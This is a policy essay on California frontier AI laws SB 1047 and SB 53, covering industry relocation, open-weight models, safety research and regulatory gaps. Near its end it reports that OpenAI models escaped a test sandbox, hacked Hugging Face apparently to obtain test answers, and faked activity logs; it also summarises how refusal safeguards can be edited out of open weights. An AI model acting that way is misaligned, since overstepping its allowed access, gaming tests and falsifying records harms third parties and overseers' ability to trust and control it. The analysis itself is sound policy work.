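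Companies have also changed their practices to suit European law. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers in many countries still use the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, as the Brussels effect would predict. Only Mistral, a French developer, referred to the AI Act, and it did so in a supplementary document. But privacy policies are a poor measure of an AI safety law's effects. OpenAI (2025) announced that it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and asked California to align its rules with such standards.

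### California after SB 53

OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would make engineers and entrepreneurs leave California. By November 2026, SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, and the largest developers were expanding in California.

In 2023 Anthropic had 160 people in a 17,000-square-foot building in San Francisco. Kaufman (2026), in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk*, reports that the company has since taken nearly a million square feet in the city's financial district, including a building on a 13-year lease that it will move into in 2027. Its staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, though not all of them are in California. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before offering shares to the public, still lists its head office in San Francisco.

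OpenAI was also growing in the region and signed a major lease in Silicon Valley, according to Neely (2026) in *This time, San Francisco’s office boom is flowing south*. In August 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, explains that OpenAI's own models had escaped testing and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably not have asked for a stricter law if it had been planning to leave because of SB 53.

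The law does not seem to have deterred investors either. Kaufman cites figures showing that Anthropic and OpenAI together received more than half of the venture capital invested in California in 2026. Both are large enough to be subject to SB 53's heavier duties. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Even a $20 million compliance bill would be about 0.0025 percent of those commitments.

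Data on the wider office market mostly support the same conclusion, though the vacancy figures conflict. Tenants had leased about 6.4 million square feet in San Francisco by mid-June, a pace that would bring the year's total to the level of the 1996 peak, according to The Real Deal's *SF office leasing activity rides AI wave to near 30-year high* (2026). The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026) cites data from CBRE, a property company, showing that the vacancy rate fell from 34.7 to 29.7 percent in a year, the largest drop in the country. Kaufman cites another company's data, which showed a small rise to 26.8 percent. The two companies measure different sets of buildings, and Kaufman thinks AI companies are filling the best ones while older offices stay empty. If so, vacancies in older buildings are weak evidence that AI developers are leaving.

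These figures don't show how fast California would have grown without SB 53. AI was booming everywhere, which could have hidden a few departures. Any company that did leave may also have had other reasons. IBTimes UK's *The Exodus Continues* (2026) describes businesses considering a move because of Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires. An AI founder who moved to Texas in 2026 might have left because of that tax. The founder would probably still have had to comply with SB 53 to keep selling in California.

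Companies were also leaving California before anyone proposed a frontier AI law. a16z's own examples included the technology company HPE, which announced its move to Houston in 2020, and Tesla, which announced its move to Austin in 2021. San Francisco and San Jose both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023.

What happened under SB 53 is weak evidence of what SB 1047 would have done. A developer might accept a duty to publish a safety framework but leave to avoid audits and the risk of a large damages claim. The evidence does count against the broader prediction that any frontier AI law would drive companies away.

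### Are safety rules helping Chinese developers catch up?

When opponents of SB 1047 warned about foreign rivals, they mostly meant Chinese ones. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wrote in June that DeepSeek's previous 15 months had shown that Chinese labs could build open models close to the frontier while spending far less on computation than American labs. It added that these models have weaker safeguards. If American rules helped such models win users, risk could rise even if no American developer moved.

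The timing makes it hard to blame state safety laws for this trend. No American state had a frontier AI law in force for most of the fifteen months from March 2025 to June 2026, since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. SB 1047 could not have been the cause either. In August 2024, before the legislature passed that bill, a16z was already warning that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models.

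Other causes are easier to identify. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls probably hold Chinese developers back, but they also give developers there a strong reason to get more out of each chip, which fits the low costs that CEPS describes. Another cause may be distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025. A lab that distils an American model benefits from expensive research without paying for it, whether or not the American developer has published a safety framework.

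Safety rules could belong on this list only if they slowed American developers. SB 53 gives developers little reason to slow down, because they don't need anyone's permission to release a model. SB 1047 could have caused longer delays because it would have set conditions for release.

A delay would have helped Chinese developers less than it seems, because labs that rely on distillation need a stronger model to copy from. If an American company released its next model three months late, the labs that distil its models would also have to wait. Only labs that had found their own methods would gain the full three months.

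The EU regulates AI more heavily than the United States and trails far behind it in frontier development, so Europe is another place to look for the effect of rules. In April 2026 the EU's AI Office asked more than 100 experts what was holding Europe back. The European Commission's summary of their answers, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings on EU competitiveness* (2026), lists computing infrastructure and the energy to power it as the most urgent priorities. The experts also wanted more capital for growing companies, better ways to attract and keep talented people, and clearer law on training data.

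The regulation on that list concerns copyright and data protection, as GovAI's findings would suggest. The summary doesn't include the AI Act's safety duties among the obstacles, and it counts Europe's "regulatory strength" among the assets the EU could use as leverage. The EU's AI Office wrote the summary and may have been reluctant to criticise the law it enforces. But a shortage of computing power and capital would have held Europe back with or without the act.

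### How much movement would make a law backfire?

Under the formula introduced earlier, whether a law backfires depends on what share of risky development leaves, how much riskier that development becomes, and how much safer the law makes the rest. Observed movement since SB 53 is close to zero, well below the break-even point for a law that does a reasonable amount of good.

SB 53 may not do much good, though. If it cuts risk by only 1 percent among the developers who stay, and those who leave become three times as risky, losing just half a percent of development would make the law increase total risk. Office leases and hiring figures rule out a mass departure, but they could never reveal so small a loss.

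SB 1047 would have given developers more reason to leave, but it was also meant to do more good. Suppose it had cut risk by 10 percent among those who stayed. Suppose also that developers with no customers in California accounted for 3 percent of the risk, and that all of them left and became three times as risky. Total risk afterwards, as a share of what it was before, would be

0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 3 = 0.963

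Risk would still have fallen by 3.7 percent, though the departures would have cancelled nearly two thirds of the law's benefit.

The same sum works for foreign rivals if the 3 percent stands for users who switch to less safe models from abroad. But competition could also make the remaining developers less careful, which the calculation so far leaves out. If fear of falling behind led them to hurry their safety tests, so that the law cut their risk by only 2 percent instead of 10, total risk would be

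0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.041

That is 4.1 percent higher than before, so the law would have backfired. In this example, whether the law backfires depends on how the developers who stay act under pressure, and counting those who leave would not show that.

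## Do frontier AI rules weaken open models and the safety research that uses them?

SB 1047 would have given companies a reason to keep the weights of their most powerful models private, because a court could have held them responsible for harm that other people did with copies. Safety researchers would probably have lost little at first, because they can do much of their work with open weights on models far below the bill's threshold. After the veto, the leading American developers kept their best models closed anyway, and by mid-2026 the most powerful open models came from China.

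A developer cannot recall published weights or see what people do with the copies. Opponents argue that if a law holds the developer responsible for those copies, or requires it to be able to shut them down, its safest course is not to publish. On their account, outside researchers then lose a model they could have studied in detail, so they find fewer flaws and invent fewer safeguards, and AI ends up more dangerous than without the law.

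### What the bill asked of a developer that published weights

In the spring of 2024, publishers of open weights had good reason to worry about SB 1047. The bill's 16 April text defined a "full shutdown" as stopping a model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer controlled by "a person", which could have meant the developer or anyone at all. The developer's safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not enable someone else to produce a dangerous derivative. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. However much training other people added, the result never counted as a new model for which a new developer was responsible.

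Legislators then rewrote both rules three times.

| Version | Copies the developer had to be able to shut down | When a fine-tuner took over as developer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | All copies and derivatives in the control of "a person" | Never |
| Early June | Not those available under a standard public licence | Above 25 percent of the original training computation |
| 20 June | Derivatives the developer controlled, but also "a covered model" without that limit | From 3 × 10^25 operations |
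| Final | Only models and derivatives the developer controlled | From 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost more than $10 million |

According to Transformer, Wiener had said in early June that the shutdown rule applied only to models in the developer's possession, and he promised amendments to make this clear. The first attempt was hard to read. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that it excused developers from shutting down a model that people had obtained under a licence "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis", meaning roughly a licence that anyone could have. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a blog post by a supporter of the bill, welcomed the clarity but pointed out that, for safety, this meant exempting open models from the shutdown duty because they could not comply with it. By August the duty no longer gave developers a reason to keep weights private,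 and if anything it was lighter for those that had released them.

The rule on fine-tuning was harder to get right. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047* (2024), noted that the fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations left the original developer responsible for a model even after someone else had added nearly a third as much training again. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote, and its solution was to let a state body change the threshold later. For larger models, the fixed threshold favored the original developer more than the percentage it replaced. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a fine-tuner would have become responsible after adding 3 percent more training, rather than the 25 percent required by the earlier rule.

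The $10 million floor, added in August, had less effect than its reputation suggests. A fine-tuner became a developer only by passing both this floor and the compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* cites a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in early 2024, or $110 million on older rented chips. At those prices, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $21 million to $33 million, so anyone who reached the compute threshold had already passed the floor. The floor would have started to matter only after prices had fallen by half or more. It reassured people who fine-tuned cheaply, but the argument here concerns the company deciding whether to publish a model. That company got no such assurance, since it was now the only party with any duties.

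Developers of open models remained exposed under SB 1047 through clauses that people discussed less than the kill switch. The final text limited several duties, including incident reporting and protection against tampering, to derivatives "controlled by the developer". It did not apply that limit to the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards, or to the ban on releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also had to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative, but only "to the extent reasonably possible", which may be limited when a copy runs on someone else's computer.

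A developer could still have published a powerful model if it had good grounds for thinking the release added little danger. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, courts deciding whether a developer had materially enabled a harm would often ask whether the wrongdoer could have caused it anyway. Calvin writes that the developer would not be liable, for example, if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

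OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025, though no law required it. Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model, it fine-tuned the model to be as good at biology and hacking as it could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that the altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and added at most a little to what people could already do in biology with other open models. That result contributed to the decision to publish. Under SB 1047, a developer whose model failed such a test would have had a strong reason to withhold it, as the bill intended. The opponents' case depends on how many models that passed would also have been withheld because company lawyers were unsure how a jury would rule.

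### What researchers do with weights

Users of a closed model see its answers, but someone who has the weights can also record and change the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, which interpretability research requires. They can also retrain the model, which researchers need to do to test whether safeguards survive an attack, and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat the experiment.

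Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, show what this makes possible. They gave 13 open chat models harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the internal activity that each kind produced, and took the difference between the two averages. The result is a direction in the space of the model's internal states. When they erased that direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. The finding explains something about how refusal works, and also why it is so fragile, since an attacker can edit the direction out of the weights without any further training. (Under SB 1047, a copy altered this way would have counted as a derivative whatever it cost, because the $10 million condition applied only to fine-tuned copies.)

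O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) looked for a sturdier safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. Those models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the removed material. The defence is partial, because the models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt. It is designed for open models in particular, since it doesn't depend on a developer watching what users do.

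A third study, *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), used both closed and open models. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave disturbing answers about a fifth of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. They found a similar effect in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba.

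### How much of this work needs a covered model

None of the open models in these studies comes near the threshold of 10^26 operations. The estimates below assume that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a common rule of thumb.

| Study | Open model with the most training | Approximate operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 6 × 10^24 | 6 percent |
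| Betley and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 5 × 10^24 | 5 percent |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Their own, 6.9 billion parameters | 2 × 10^22 | 0.02 percent |

Three studies are a small sample, but all the safety research that opponents could cite in their 2024 letters had used models that SB 1047 would not have covered. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation goes into AI models, dates the first one above 10^26 operations to February 2025. That model, xAI's Grok-3, was closed at launch. One opponent quoted in THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) acknowledged that no open model had reached the threshold, but objected that the bill would keep open models from advancing any further.

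Open models then improved a great deal, probably without crossing the line. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* calls the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It activates only a fraction of them for any one token, 104 billion according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, and the amount of computation depends on that smaller number. To reach 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to train it on

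10^26 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

That is about twelve times the leaked figure for GPT-4. The rule of thumb leaves out the later, growing stage of trial-and-error training, so the estimate could be quite inaccurate. But it suggests researchers could have had an open model close to the frontier in 2026 even if nobody had published a covered one.

Opponents have a stronger case about the future. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the strongest models, and a safeguard that works at 7 billion parameters may fail at a hundred times that size. Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is right, models just over that threshold will soon be ordinary, and researchers confined to models below it would be studying systems less and less like the ones people use. The bill would have reduced this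 problem as computation got cheaper, because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

### Access without release

A developer can let researchers study a closed model without releasing its weights, which could make up for part of the loss. Betley and colleagues got their main result through OpenAI's ordinary paid fine-tuning service, without access to GPT-4o's weights. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, runs large open models on shared machines and lets researchers read and change the models' internal activity over the internet. The same software could in principle give researchers this deeper access to a closed model while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

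Researchers would lose independence if they had to rely on companies for access to models. A company can choose whom to admit, forbid some experiments, and replace the model halfway through a study, and it has an obvious motive to turn away critics. Researchers who download a model don't need the company's permission to study it. The final text of SB 1047 required developers to show auditors their unredacted safety documents but gave academics and other outside researchers no right to study a covered model. A law that also gave them that right would be much less open to the charge that it hinders safety research.

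### Who published weights after the veto

The two years after the veto show what happened to open models without SB 1047. SB 53 was in force for the last part of that time, but it did not make developers liable for other people's copies of their models.

Meta, the best-known American publisher of open weights, began to pull back from open releases on its own. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that more capable AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. A year later, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked developers by their best model and listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 as closed, along with the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's AI company.

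OpenAI moved slightly toward open models in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed the release for more safety tests, saying that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. SB 1047 would not have covered the models because they cost too little to train. The larger one took about 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $4 million to $6 million at $2 to $3 an hour.

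xAI publishes old models after it has replaced them. It released the weights of its best 2024 model in August 2025, under a licence that, as The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports, allows research but forbids using the model to train other large ones. Musk promised Grok 3 within about six months, and TechBriefly (2026) reports that he confirmed the plan in February 2026. Grok 3 is the one model here whose publication SB 1047 might clearly have affected, and Musk had supported the bill. Even so, a year-old model is fairly safe to publish under a test that asks what a wrongdoer could have done anyway, because by then stronger open models are available. The bill would have pressed hardest on a company that wanted to publish the best model in the world on the day it was finished, and no American company was doing that.

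Chinese developers came closest. In July 2026, Interconnects ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 third in the world and GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), fifth. It attributes the developers' openness mainly to their need to win users, attention and feedback, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. Alibaba had long kept its largest models closed and sold access through its cloud business, but that same week it announced a very large model with open weights. Xi Jinping also publicly committed China to open-source AI. However, Moonshot's licence requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement first if their revenue exceeds $20 million a year (Willison 2026).

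American companies adopted these models quickly. Fortune (2026) reports that the programming startup Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work. Startups had feared that SB 1047 would cut them off from open models. The bill never became law, but they still lost a leading American supplier and turned to foreign ones.

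Meta retreated from open models even though Newsom vetoed SB 1047. If he had signed it, the retreat would have looked like proof that the bill's opponents were right. Anyone who blames a safety law for a company's decision to close its models therefore has to rule out the ordinary reasons first: competition, the cost of training, and the company's own worries about misuse. The same difficulty arises with companies leaving California. Meta's retreat doesn't refute the opponents' prediction, though, because a company with two reasons to withhold a model is less likely to publish it than a company with one. SB 1047 might have turned Meta's caution into a fixed policy or stopped xAI from promising anything.

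### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, dozens of technology companies published a joint letter defending open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir among the first to sign, and reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, although most of their own models are closed. Anthropic did not sign. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison reports 235 signatories by early August and interprets the letter as an attempt to head off federal limits on open weights. Interconnects, citing Axios, reports that the federal government had considered several measures against Chinese models, including making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted the models. The legal threat to open weights in 2026 therefore came from the federal government, over national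 security, and the letter names no state law.

Its safety argument is nevertheless the one from 2024. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that a few closed providers would be "single points of failure", and that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Its signatories compare AI to open-source software, where many people examine the code and fix its flaws. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because users of open-source software can install the fixed version and most want to, while someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it will keep the old copy and can undo any safeguards in the new one. The signatories partly concede this when they acknowledge that developers cannot control released weights and that altered versions are hard to trace.

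The signatories give no example of safety research that depended on open weights, and many of them have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. But the signatories also include EleutherAI, the research group that produced *Deep Ignorance*, and Goodfire, which does interpretability research.

### When publishing is the dangerous choice

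Opponents of SB 1047 treated each unpublished model as a loss to safety, but some of its supporters thought publication was often the greater danger. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm and that forbidding illegal uses in the licence does nothing about it, as Kohler reports. Brookings puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from a leading open model at $2.50, which supports his argument. Ball (2025) is sympathetic to open models but accepts much of this. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, he notes that developers often cannot monitor how people use an open model and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will remain. In 2025 he thought the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change with the next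 generation.

By October 2026 there was more reason to worry about open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed a single click from the victim. A fix can become public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to work out the flaw. A company that runs a closed model can refuse such requests or suspend the customer, but nobody can do that to a person who runs GLM 5.3 on their own machines. These attacks fall well short of the critical harms in SB 1047, but an attack on infrastructure would need the same skills.

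The usual reply is that defenders need these models too. A browser maker could run the same experiment on its own fixes and send out the urgent ones faster, and a hospital may want to test its network without showing a closed provider where the holes are. Defenders also benefit from the delay before open models catch up. Epoch AI found in the same month that the best open models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If companies with access to closed models use those months to find and repair flaws, fewer will remain when a comparable open model is released. Interconnects calls this delay a "natural buffer". It argues that publishing even Anthropic's Mythos in July 2026 would have done relatively little harm, but that a model well ahead of everything else should not be open. The overall lag was about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*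 (2026) puts it at four, so defenders don't have much time.

Another reply is that strong open models cut into the profits of closed developers, who then have less to spend on the next generation. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, has called open models "inherently decelerationist" for this reason. According to Interconnects, the slower pace is good for society because it leaves more time to solve hard problems. If open models do slow the frontier, a law that reduced open releases might speed it up, a perverse effect that hardly anyone mentioned in 2024.

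Discouraging open releases could therefore raise catastrophic risk or lower it, and the research argument is only one part of the sum. Some invented numbers show how large that part would have to be. Suppose a law cuts catastrophic risk by 10 percent, and research with open models would cut it by a proportion *R* if there were no law. Suppose the law costs researchers a quarter of that benefit, because the rest comes from small models, foreign ones or special access. The law breaks even when

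0.9 × (1 − 0.75R) = 1 − R

which gives an *R* of about 0.31. Research with open models would have to be on course to remove nearly a third of all catastrophic risk before the loss of a quarter of it made the law perverse. If the law put a stop to all such research, 10 percent would be enough.

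## Have frontier AI laws made the public safer or given it false reassurance?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also argued that it could backfire, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". So far, there is little evidence that SB 53, the milder law he signed a year later, has had this effect. SB 53 has achieved less than many safety advocates wanted, and it did not apply to one of the most alarming AI incidents of 2026. But state officials responded to that gap by proposing stricter rules, which suggests that the law had not falsely reassured them.

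Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting on frontier AI, and he said that companies had to adopt safety protocols. But he worried that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks.

### When reassurance does harm

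A gap in coverage does not make a law perverse. If SB 1047 had taken effect and someone had built a dangerous model too small for it to cover, that model would have been just as dangerous without the law. The law would have made the public less safe only if three things had happened:

1. People came to believe that the law controlled more of the risk than it did.
2. Because of that belief, they dropped a precaution or never took one they would otherwise have taken.
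3. The missing precaution would have prevented more harm than the law did.

Ordinary people can do little about frontier models, so false reassurance matters mostly when it affects officials, companies and their customers. A legislator might vote against a bill on small models because they believed the state had already dealt with AI. A hospital might skip its own tests of a model because the developer had filed its safety documents. A developer might do what the law required and drop a voluntary safeguard that went further. Newsom's veto message said SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security, but he did not say which precautions people would abandon, and he cited no evidence that they would abandon any.

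How much harm the reassurance has to do depends on where the danger lies. Let *m* be the share of catastrophic risk that comes from covered models, and suppose the law cuts that part by 10 percent. Total risk falls by 0.1*m*. If false reassurance raises the risk from all other models by a proportion *r*, it adds (1 − *m*)*r*. The law breaks even when

r = 0.1m / (1 − m)

| Share of risk from covered models | Cut in total risk from the law | Rise in other models' risk that would cancel it |
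|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 8 percent | 40 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 2 percent | 2.5 percent |

Newsom's argument depends heavily on his premise about small models. If they account for most of the danger, a little complacency about them would be enough to make the law backfire, but people would have to become remarkably careless about them if most of the danger comes from large models.

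### Can small models be as dangerous as large ones?

Newsom was right that a fixed threshold would cover less and less of what AI can do. OpenAI released the larger gpt-oss model about two and a half years after GPT-4. It is better than GPT-4 at hard mathematics and programming problems, but training it took about a seventh as much computation, or less. If each chip did about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of SB 1047's threshold. As the June 2024 coalition had warned, the bill would have missed developers that later matched a covered model with less computation.

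Developers can also make a model more capable without a larger training run by letting it work longer on each answer, connecting it to software tools, or running many copies that divide a task between them. None of that computation counts towards a threshold based on training. A small developer can also distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's outputs.

But large developers can use these methods too, and they apply them to better models. OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss as dangerous as it could, and even that version fell short of the company's o3. Kimi K3 comes closest to confirming Newsom's prediction, because it approached the frontier probably without reaching the compute threshold. But it is hardly the small, specialised model he had in mind.

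Small models of 2026 are more capable than the largest models of 2023, but new dangerous capabilities still tend to appear first in the largest models. A law with a compute threshold is therefore better suited to catching a dangerous capability when it first appears than to controlling it after it has spread.

Supporters of SB 1047 could reply to Newsom that covering the most powerful models is better than covering none. If he thought the bill left out dangerous small models, he could have signed it and asked for a second law. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also attacked the alternative Newsom seemed to prefer, regulating AI according to how people use it. Mowshowitz argued that a state that lets companies build unsafe models and then restricts their uses has no way to enforce the restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves".

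Lawmakers can also revise a threshold, although SB 1047 made this harder than its supporters suggested. The state agency in charge could not have lowered the $100 million floor, so it could not have extended the law to a $5 million model. Other governments have handled this better. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the general one. The EU's threshold is lower than California's, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

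Newsom objected that SB 1047 could give the public false security because it covered only a few large developers. He did not apply that objection to SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue threshold. By that reasoning, SB 53 should give more false security than the bill he vetoed.

The California Legislature warned in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the state's Department of Technology can advise legislators on redefining whom the law covers. Governor Newsom does not seem to have been trying to lull the public either. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stronger rules, quotes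 him as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### What SB 53 did in its first year

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so a fair test of its first year is how much the state and the public learned from it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Scott Singer and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the law. AI changes so quickly that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to produce evidence in the meantime. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what the companies say.

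Singer and colleagues call the law "a critical first step", but they are partly judging their own idea. The law's approach comes from the post-veto report in which Bommasani and colleagues, including Singer, adopted "trust but verify" as their guiding principle. John Bailey of AEI supports mandatory transparency on the grounds that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. He adds that the state laws hold developers to safety commitments.

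Companies have published longer safety frameworks since the law passed. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

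SB 53 deserves only some of the credit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, before the law took effect. All five companies in the institute's finding were among them. European rules were pushing them in the same direction.

The law did give these documents legal force, because a large developer can now face a penalty for breaking its own framework. That could backfire, since a company that promises more can be fined for more, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend promising less. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached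 certain danger points.

The timing fits the idea that the law caused the retreat, but competition would explain it equally well. A company that expects its rivals to keep going has a reason to drop a promise to stop, whether or not the promise is legally binding. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing developers that fall under SB 53 with similar ones that don't, or by checking whether companies weakened the promises the law makes binding more than their other promises. If the law did cause some of the retreat, it led companies to drop voluntary precautions, as the argument about false reassurance requires, though because of liability rather than complacency.

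The first public dispute over SB 53 was about a promise of this kind. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its framework required for such a model, which were meant to stop it from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed the safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of such independence. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

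Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said that SB 53 sets a low standard, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. The dispute suggests that even this standard is hard to enforce, because a company that writes its own rules can word them vaguely and later explain what it meant.

Nobody outside the state government can easily tell how many incidents companies have reported. On its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, the Office of Emergency Services invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially, and the California Legislature exempted those reports from the state's public records law. Confidentiality can be useful because a detailed account of a security failure might help the next attacker. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Until then, a year with no known reports could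 mean that nothing serious happened, that companies did not report what happened, or that the reports are confidential, and the public could easily assume that nothing serious happened.

At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

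Her remark points to the law's main weakness, its reliance on companies' disclosures without requiring anyone independent to check them. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted that the state would have to depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles of AI governance and finds only partial or vague agreement. It concludes that SB 53 discloses what companies intend, while the principles call for demonstrated safety. That verdict depends largely on the choice of principles, since few disclosure laws would pass a test that demands proof of safety. Still, the law falls short of "trust but verify" if the state cannot check companies' claims.

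That makes whistleblowers especially important, and SB 53 protects fewer of them than SB 1047 would have. Its main protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. An engineer on another team who noticed something dangerous would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report illegal conduct, but dangerous conduct at an AI company may not be illegal.

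### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks and confined them to an environment with no direct route to the open internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models.

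OpenAI did not have to report the incident to the state under SB 53. The law requires developers to report incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. They must also report a model that dangerously deceives its developer, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Mission Local reports that outside investigators found the models had faked parts of their activity logs, so someone could argue that the deception rule applied. But an official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

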